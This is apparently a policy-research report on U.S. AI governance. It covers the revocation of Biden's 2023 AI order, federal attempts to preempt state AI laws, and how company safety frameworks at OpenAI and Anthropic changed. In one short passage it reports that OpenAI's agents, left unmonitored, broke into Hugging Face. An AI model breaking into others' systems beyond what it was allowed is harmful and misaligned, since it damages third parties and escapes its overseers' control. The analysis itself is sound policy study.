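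Mace's shift is some of the best evidence that the order itself provoked opposition. But the order hadn't changed between December, when she described its reporting duty without objecting to it, and March. In those months the attorneys general wrote their letter and Trump secured the Republican nomination, so she may simply have followed her party. Rounds is closer to the kind of senator Green-Lowe worried about losing, someone open to a law who disliked the order. But in December 2023 he still wanted a law and the Senate was still holding its AI forums, so the order hadn't ended the effort by then.

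### Who attacked the order, and which parts

On the day Biden signed the order, NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called it a "back-door regulatory scheme". *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023), published the same day by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, accused Biden of copying Europe's technology policy. Both groups responded to a long document within hours, so they probably already had views on the subject. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, found many of the order's goals "laudable" but feared that they would lead to a new regulator, and compared the order to Obamacare.

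Investors mainly disliked the computing threshold. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz attacked efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (the threshold is measured in FLOPs, or computing operations) and promised that his firm would oppose politicians who held back American technology, TIME reported. By the following July he and his partner Marc Andreessen had endorsed Trump. On a podcast, Horowitz read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order and said it sounded like a good plan. He added that they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner, according to Fortune (2024). This directly links the industry to the campaign, but Trump had already promised in Iowa, seven months earlier, to cancel the order, so the investors may only have been encouraging him by then.

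Trump gave a different reason in Iowa. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* describes him accusing the Homeland Security Secretary of using AI to censor political speech. In one sentence, he promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The platform's phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" continued this theme. The order's sections on equity and discrimination made the charge easier to make, though these provisions were not unpopular. In the Ipsos poll, more than 70% of Republicans supported guidance to stop AI from being used to discriminate in housing and federal programs.

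Critics also objected to who had influenced the order. Two weeks before the signing, Politico revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks (Fortune, 2023). According to VentureBeat, Politico later reported that researchers at RAND, which advises the government on policy, had strongly influenced the order's requirements for companies, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. If that is right, people close to the safety movement did help shape the reporting duty, as some opponents claimed.

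In April 2024, *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, combined these complaints. It objected to Paul Christiano's appointment at the AI Safety Institute, tied effective altruism to the disgraced cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, and blamed the order for political bias in Google's Gemini models. It also called the emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's model bill "authoritarian".

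The attack on the bill is some evidence against the theory that advocates could have avoided the backlash by going to Congress. The Center for AI Policy had done that, but the writer still treated its bill as part of the same plot and linked the group to Open Philanthropy, one of the funders that had turned the group down. In Green-Lowe's defense, a conservative magazine might never have noticed such a small group's bill without the order.

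Cruz also attacked bills and executive action together. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, from the summer of 2024, he accused AI companies of exaggerating "theoretical" dangers and placing former employees in government to write rules that would protect the companies from competitors. He was speaking at a committee meeting on bills, some of which had sponsors from both parties.

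Opponents also kept fighting AI regulation after the order was revoked. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in lobbying Trump against signing his own AI order in May 2026. This is good evidence that much of the opposition to Biden's 2023 order came from people who dislike AI regulation under any president, although that order was unusually easy to attack.

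### Whether Trump would have revoked anything of Biden's

Trump revoked the AI order as one of 78 items in a document that didn't explain what was wrong with it. He seems to have been clearing away his predecessor's work. His 2026 order on testing models also suggests he could accept a version of the policy under his own name.

The list of 78 items was very long by past standards. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, Trump revoked eleven of Barack Obama's executive orders on taking office in 2017, Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009, and Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year. Some of the 78 items are memoranda, so the comparison isn't exact, but the bar for revoking an order was clearly lower in 2025 than in those earlier transitions.

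Still, Trump left Biden's order on AI data centers in place in January 2025, though he replaced it with his own six months later. MPR News (2025) noted that he also took credit for Stargate, a data center project that was well underway in Texas before he took office. He had singled out the 2023 order more than a year before revoking it, so he did not revoke it merely as one of a batch.

Executive orders on AI can survive a change of party. Trump signed one in 2019 telling agencies to prioritize AI research, and another late in his first term on "trustworthy" AI in government. Biden kept both. Aaron Cooper, of the software trade group BSA, told Fortune in 2024 that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagreed, arguing that Trump's orders had aimed to promote innovation and remove barriers to AI, while Biden's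 laid the groundwork for regulation and invoked the Defense Production Act.

Both have a point, but about different parts of the order. The provisions on how agencies use AI resembled those from Trump's first term, and many of the structures OMB built on them survived 2025. The reporting duty on developers, which had no first-term precedent, did not survive. If Trump had cared only about whose name was on a policy, he would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

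### What research finds about revoked orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examines why some executive orders last longer than others. It applies survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and what shortens its life, to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results support Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends both on its own features and on the later political climate.

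In *Between Two Fires*, Thrower followed 2,951 non-ceremonial executive orders from 1955 to 2013 and recorded for each year whether a president had amended or revoked them. She estimated the chances of both outcomes together in one statistical model, since the two decisions may be related. Presidents revoked 972 of the orders (33%) and substantively amended 330 (11%), though some orders may be in both groups. The average chance of revocation in any one year was only 1.1%.

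The next table applies her main findings to the 2023 order.

| Factor | Association with revocation | The 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Political distance between the order and what the new president could put in its place | More likely | Large |
| President's party controls Congress | More likely | True from January 2025 |
| Prominence | More likely | High |
| Length, as a measure of complexity | More likely | The longest ever issued, according to Mace |
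| Cites a statute passed within the previous year | Less likely | Biden based the reporting duty on a 1950 statute |
| Concerns foreign policy | Less likely | Mostly domestic |
| Different parties held power when the president signed it | Less likely | True, since Republicans held the House |

Some of these effects are large. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president faced a Congress of the opposing party, and 83% lower when public disapproval of the president was 46% than when it was 28%.

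Most of the factors in the table pointed toward revocation. A forecaster who knew them in October 2023 would have expected Trump to revoke the order if he won with a Republican Congress, even without a backlash against AI safety. The result for prominence gives Yglesias some support. But controversial presidential actions tend to attract attention, so the controversy may explain both the coverage and the revocation.

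Thrower's data end in 2013, before Trump's much larger purge, and they measure whether an order formally stays in force, not whether agencies keep carrying it out. Her results are also averages, so they can't show why one president revoked one order.

### Whether a narrower order would have lasted

An order limited to severe risks, without the sections on civil rights, would have been shorter and harder for Trump to describe as left-wing censorship, but he might still have revoked it.

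The most serious objections from Congress and business were to the provisions on severe risks. McMorris Rodgers, Rounds and the attorneys general objected to the reporting duty or its legal basis, and Horowitz objected to the computing threshold. Removing the civil-rights sections would have left those provisions in place, and a narrower order might even have made the reporting duty more conspicuous.

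Biden's security policies are a useful but imperfect comparison. The agreements to test models survived, but the proposed reporting rule did not, and Trump ordered an overhaul of the framework for screening DNA orders, although hardly anyone would call biological threats a partisan issue. So a focus on security wasn't enough to protect a policy. The testing agreements had the added advantages of being voluntary and not depending on the 2023 order.

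An order without the civil-rights sections or the reporting duty might well have lasted. But it would have contained little beyond voluntary testing and technical guidance, most of which survived anyway. To protect those parts, advocates would have given up the reporting duty, which was the only part that bound developers.

Biden might not have wanted a narrow order anyway. Two days after he signed the 2023 order, Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a London speech on AI safety whether it was "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She called for attention to the "full spectrum of AI risk", according to Fortune. Civil-rights groups were part of the coalition behind Biden's policy, and he would have lost some of its support if the order had ignored their concerns.

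As a rough guess, dropping only the civil-rights sections might have raised the order's chance of surviving Trump's first month from almost nothing to one in five. He could still have revoked it later, and the investors who objected to the threshold would have kept asking him to.

### What would settle the question

The polls justify fairly high confidence that Republican voters did not turn against AI safety because of the order. Organized opposition to AI rules also clearly existed before October 2023 and continued after January 2025. The evidence about Congress is much weaker, since it is mostly public statements by a handful of Republicans, who may have said what suited their party at the time. Advocates could have lost the support of a few senators because of the order without any public sign of it, and by Green-Lowe's reasoning a few senators might matter a great deal.

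Interviews with Republican staff who worked on AI bills in both the fall of 2023 and the spring of 2024 would help most, especially staff for members like Rounds who wanted a law. They would know whether their bosses refused to sponsor a bill because of the order, and whether lobbyists had already persuaded their bosses to refuse. Emails from the time would be better than memories, since many of these people now work in an administration or for companies with a stake in the answer.

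The most useful documents on the revocation are the transition team's working lists for the order that canceled 78 Biden actions. They might show who proposed including the AI order, the reason given, and why the data center order was not included. Drafts of the 2024 platform could show whether investors suggested the line on AI or only approved of it afterwards. Campaign and transition papers usually stay in private hands, and White House records from Trump's second term will not open to public requests until at least January 2034.

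## Can state laws withstand federal preemption?

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not affect state laws, so opponents of AI regulation had to challenge those separately. They have tried through Congress, the White House, a federal agency and the courts. Gaikwad and colleagues note that, as of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

### How Washington can displace a state law

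Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Congress can use this power most clearly through express preemption, a clause in a statute that specifies which state laws it displaces. Without such a clause, a court can still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company cannot obey both. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state laws through regulations, but only if Congress has given them the authority.

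Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, so that a state has to choose between its law and the money. Finally, a company or the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law on constitutional grounds other than preemption, such as free speech.

An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, because a president cannot write statutes. He can only tell federal lawyers to sue and agencies to use whatever powers Congress has given them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

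### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule lets opponents strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. In June the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around the rule by requiring states to comply with the ban if they wanted money from a federal broadband program. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer that the new money was "a fig leaf", though he thought the revised version was easier to defend than the House's.

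The moratorium's bigger problem was that many Republicans opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia refused to vote for "the development of Skynet" (the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films). Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn also objected, as did 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

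Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted with the majority once he had lost. Still, supporters had failed to hold a simple majority for a ban that offered states and the public almost nothing in return, so they had little hope of getting 60 votes for it later.

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense act (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported him, warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to the defense act, but it usually needs votes from both parties, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called Scalise's proposal "a poison pill".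 Congress passed the act in December without the ban.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

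States mostly kept pursuing AI legislation. Six months later, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The reporter found no indication that the administration had withheld any money or sued a state on its own initiative. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," said Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's AI safety act, which passed almost unanimously.

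On 20 March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which the order could not establish. The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

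The same day, Blackburn, who had criticized the moratorium nine months earlier, published a draft bill that would override some state laws. The bill would also add a good deal of regulation, including a duty of care for developers and an Energy Department program to study loss of control. So at least one Republican critic of the moratorium was willing to accept preemption in exchange for enough federal regulation. House Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect the states' power to legislate. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

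On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already displaces a law like Colorado's AI act where the two conflict. The reasoning, which the December order had suggested, is that a state law requiring developers to alter truthful outputs may force them to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so a court would not have to follow it.

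The FTC was also late, because Colorado had already repealed the law that the agency's proposal singled out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### The lawsuits over Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of groups such as racial minorities in decisions that AI influences. On 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company's six claims relied on free speech, due process, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, which limits how much states can burden interstate trade.

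The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue preemption.

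No court ruled on the argument. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying people. It drops the mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the replacement of Colorado's act. The timing suggests it helped, and the wiki describes the new law as an attempt to address the concerns of xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's legislators had already amended the act at least once, and governors in other states had blocked similar AI bias bills because they seemed too hard on the industry. The old act probably had fewer defenders because it had never taken effect. Repealing California's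 SB 53 would be more awkward, since developers already publish documents under it.

In Minnesota, xAI has had more success in court. The state banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images of identifiable people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

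In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in the dispute over Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota says it adopted the ban to fight child sexual abuse material, so the White House's promise to leave child-protection laws alone seems to offer states little protection.

These cases are an imperfect guide to how the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would fare in court. The equal protection argument would not work against them, because they do not regulate discrimination. A free speech argument is more plausible, since SB 53 makes developers publish safety frameworks and reports, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak. Courts often uphold laws that require businesses to disclose facts, but reporting on whether a model might cause a catastrophe takes more judgment than listing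 ingredients.

### What the federal bills would displace

The preemption clauses in federal proposals have become narrower over time:

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development and other "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
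| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Federal reporting and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Federal duties in those areas, plus a power to stop a dangerous model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | A federal floor |

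The Great American AI Act draft caused the most argument over wording. It would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the three state safety laws would be "federalized" and a California law requiring summaries of training data would be preempted. Some commentators thought the clause would affect few other laws.

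Bullock thought courts would probably read "specifically regulating" more broadly. The phrase is new to federal preemption law, so he compared it with similar ones. A clause covering laws "relating to" AI development would be much broader, because it would reach any state law connected to the subject. Replacing "specifically" with "expressly," the word Congress used in its law on spam email, would make the clause narrower, because a court would look only at the state law's text. Bullock placed the draft's wording between the two and expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice.

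His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about pigs that could not walk. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from such animals, and argued that the ban regulated sales, not slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Under California's argument, any state could evade federal law by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

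The draft defined "development" to include setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. A state ban on offering chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves would, as written, regulate products already in use. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court following the slaughterhouse case could treat the ban as a rule about development. Bullock thought Idaho's law on conversational AI might be at risk for this reason. He was almost certain that the clause would displace Colorado's new act and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

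The reasoning is persuasive, but the pig case makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. As Bullock acknowledged, the meat law and the other statutes he relied on have broader preemption clauses. The draft also exempted "post-deployment activities", and a judge might give that exemption weight. If the sponsors wanted a narrow clause, they could have removed the doubt by listing the laws they meant to displace.

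Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not written yet. As AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked many of them. He feared that Congress could lock in an inadequate framework indefinitely. The three-year limit makes this less likely, though Congress could extend it.

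The November proposals avoid most of this problem by setting a federal floor. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, New York's deadline would stand. The comparison would be harder if a state required an audit every six months by any competent auditor, while federal law required one a year by a licensed auditor. The state's audits would be more frequent but perhaps less rigorous, and someone would have to decide which law protects the public more. A good bill would specify who decides and whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

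### Whether there should be one national rule

The best argument for a single national rule is that developers train a model once for the whole country. If California sets conditions on training, people in Texas and Ohio get a model built to those conditions but cannot vote for California's legislators. The federal government is also responsible for defense and foreign policy, which the most dangerous models could affect. Following fifty sets of rules would also be expensive, especially for smaller companies. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of state AI laws that rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024.

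Frontier developers have less trouble complying with state AI laws than the number of laws suggests. Most of the laws cover other subjects, such as deepfakes or employers' use of AI, and the three state safety laws are nearly identical. A developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each duty. If states started imposing incompatible requirements, a federal law could resolve the specific conflict.

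The point about Texans and Californians is stronger, but it is a reason for Congress to regulate AI development and doesn't justify stopping the states before Congress has acted. Don Beyer, who sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, accused the White House of trying to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". States are also allowed to pass laws that affect producers in other states to some extent. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. No federal law displaced that ban, whereas federal law did displace the ban in the slaughterhouse case.

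Bullock proposed a compromise in which Congress would displace state rules one issue at a time, and only where it put a working federal rule in their place. A federal audit system could then replace Illinois's audits without affecting state laws on chatbots for children. He thought most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate this compromise.

### How safe the state route is

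So far, state safety laws have withstood federal opposition much better than the 2023 order did. SB 53 has remained in force since January 2026 despite an executive order aimed at laws like it. Preemption has also become less likely for the next two years, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and Trahan's rewritten bill would protect stronger state laws. The chance that Congress preempts the three safety laws before 2029 without a comparable replacement is probably well under one in ten.

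The chance that Congress replaces the state safety laws with a federal system is much higher. Every serious federal bill on frontier AI covers the same subjects as these laws, and fewer voters support them than support laws protecting children, so negotiators could easily trade them away. Advocates might welcome the trade if the federal duties were stronger, but they should check when those duties and the preemption clause expire. If both ended together, as in the June draft, the state laws could probably take effect again, provided the states had not repealed them.

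All the main proposals would also let states keep their general consumer laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). These suits can punish a company for misleading people about a risk, but they can't easily make it test for a danger it has never mentioned.

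Colorado's experience shows that a state law can fail even without federal preemption. A company with enough money can sue, offer to support a milder law, and let legislators decide whether the original is worth defending. California would be harder to pressure than Colorado, but its legislators already weakened SB 53 substantially to get it passed. Advocates who win a state law therefore need to keep lobbyists in the state capital afterwards, which is expensive for a movement with so few.

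## Do company safety commitments last longer than executive orders?

Trump revoked the 2023 order, but he could not revoke the promises that AI companies had made to Biden. Sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that these "were not undone". Several leading developers had also published their own safety frameworks. Company promises might therefore last longer than an executive order. They also take advocates much less work than defending laws in every state capital.

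A company can leave a promise on its website while changing what the promise requires, which is a problem for this argument. The table shows separately whether each promise is still posted and whether its requirements have changed.

| Promise | Main content | What changed | Still standing in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | Test models, share information about risks, protect model weights | No formal revision after the signings | Formally, yes |
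| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Rewritten in April 2025; another rewrite announced in August 2026 | Yes, with different rules |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Rewritten in February 2026 | Yes, without the general promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards at set levels | Revised twice in 2025 | Yes |
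| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework and stay within its limits on risk | Companies have revised the frameworks | Formally, yes |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Let the government's institute test new models | Renegotiated under Trump, then extended to three more developers | Yes |

The companies told the White House they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The text doesn't specify whether a state law like California's SB 53 counts, so a company could now argue that some of its promises have lapsed.

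At the Seoul summit, companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits. As written, this promise goes further than anything in Biden's order. But each company writes its own limits and can rewrite them, and some write very little, as Bullock found with xAI.

The testing agreements have lasted best, but they also require the least of companies, because a company that lets CAISI test a model can release it whatever the results.

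### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two of the researchers independently judged all 16 companies on each indicator, using the companies' own public documents. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors.

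The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements. The companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce either and so had little to do.

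A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish what they had done, and a company with good security has some reason not to describe it. Some commitments also barely applied to a few signatories, which hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. Scores could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for useful steps even when a company did other things that undercut them. They blame much of the uncertainty on the White House, which used vague wording and set up no way to monitor the results. They suggest that companies report publicly on each promise six months after making it.

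The study also can't show how the promises fared under Trump, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before he took office.

### OpenAI's new rules and their first real test

OpenAI's original framework barred it from releasing a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, a rule the company dropped in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rule also judged a model's risk after safeguards, so this was less of a retreat than it sounds. OpenAI retreated further on persuasion, which it stopped tracking as a severe risk. It now reserves that term for harms like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

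OpenAI also added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

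A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the first condition, and it could be more careful than a reckless rival and still have weak safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that company's level.

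The framework had its first serious test in August 2026. On the 7th, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. At that level, the 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

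Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further delays, which the company attributed to Astra and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring systems were using about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitored.

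No American law clearly required OpenAI to accept these costs, so a voluntary framework can slow a company down even when delay is expensive.

The episode also exposed some weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the update when Astra reached that level.

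OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model broadly with the extra protections described in its *Safety overview*. The company had planned for government agencies and outside safety groups to test Astra, but under the framework its own leaders make the final decision.

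### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more capable models. The company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The original policy stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

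The first changes were small. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online version history to several minor lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The same month, it applied that level of safeguards to a model for the first time.

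The February 2026 version changed much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe and it needs time to match them.

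That leaves out the situation that worries safety advocates most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in such a race, but it hasn't promised to. This is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which made no exception for rivals' actions.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, some of the stronger safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The think tank RAND had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Third,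 the federal government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The third reason is evidence against the idea that company promises can outlast a change of president. Trump could not revoke Anthropic's policy, but the political climate after the 2025 reversal helped persuade the company to weaken it.

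People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works there but was writing for himself, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise to him as conditional, and that the text read as unconditional.

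Karnofsky correctly notes that Anthropic kept the power to amend its policy. A safety promise gives people little protection if the company can rewrite it when its rivals are careless, because that is when people most need it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

Overall, the changes to Anthropic's safety policy have made the company disclose more but restrained it less. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters to keep its models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic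 also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version that year.

### What keeps a company to its word

Customers help hold companies to some of their commitments, but mainly to disclose information customers want anyway. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Even OpenAI, which scored highest, did not get credit for reporting its models' limitations.

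Employees are better placed than customers to notice when a company quietly breaks a safety commitment. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of test results and of what its safety advisers recommended. These measures help if managers ignore a rule, but much less if they change it openly, as Anthropic did.

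Lawsuits for misleading the public, like the state attorneys general's case against OpenAI, also pressure companies to keep their commitments, but a company can reduce its risk of being sued by promising less.

California, New York and Illinois make large developers follow the frameworks they publish, so state law seems the best way to make safety commitments last. But the companies have separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its broader approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

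The more demanding promises may be in the document that the state cannot easily enforce. OpenAI describes its top level of hacking ability in almost the same words in both documents, but it attaches an instruction to halt development only in the Preparedness Framework. In the legal document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless it first reduces them, and it decides what is acceptable.

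Regulation has also brought back a subject OpenAI had dropped. The company stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. A year later, it included "harmful manipulation" in the legal document, which also has to satisfy European rules. OpenAI's approach is still exploratory, but the company can no longer remove the subject as freely.

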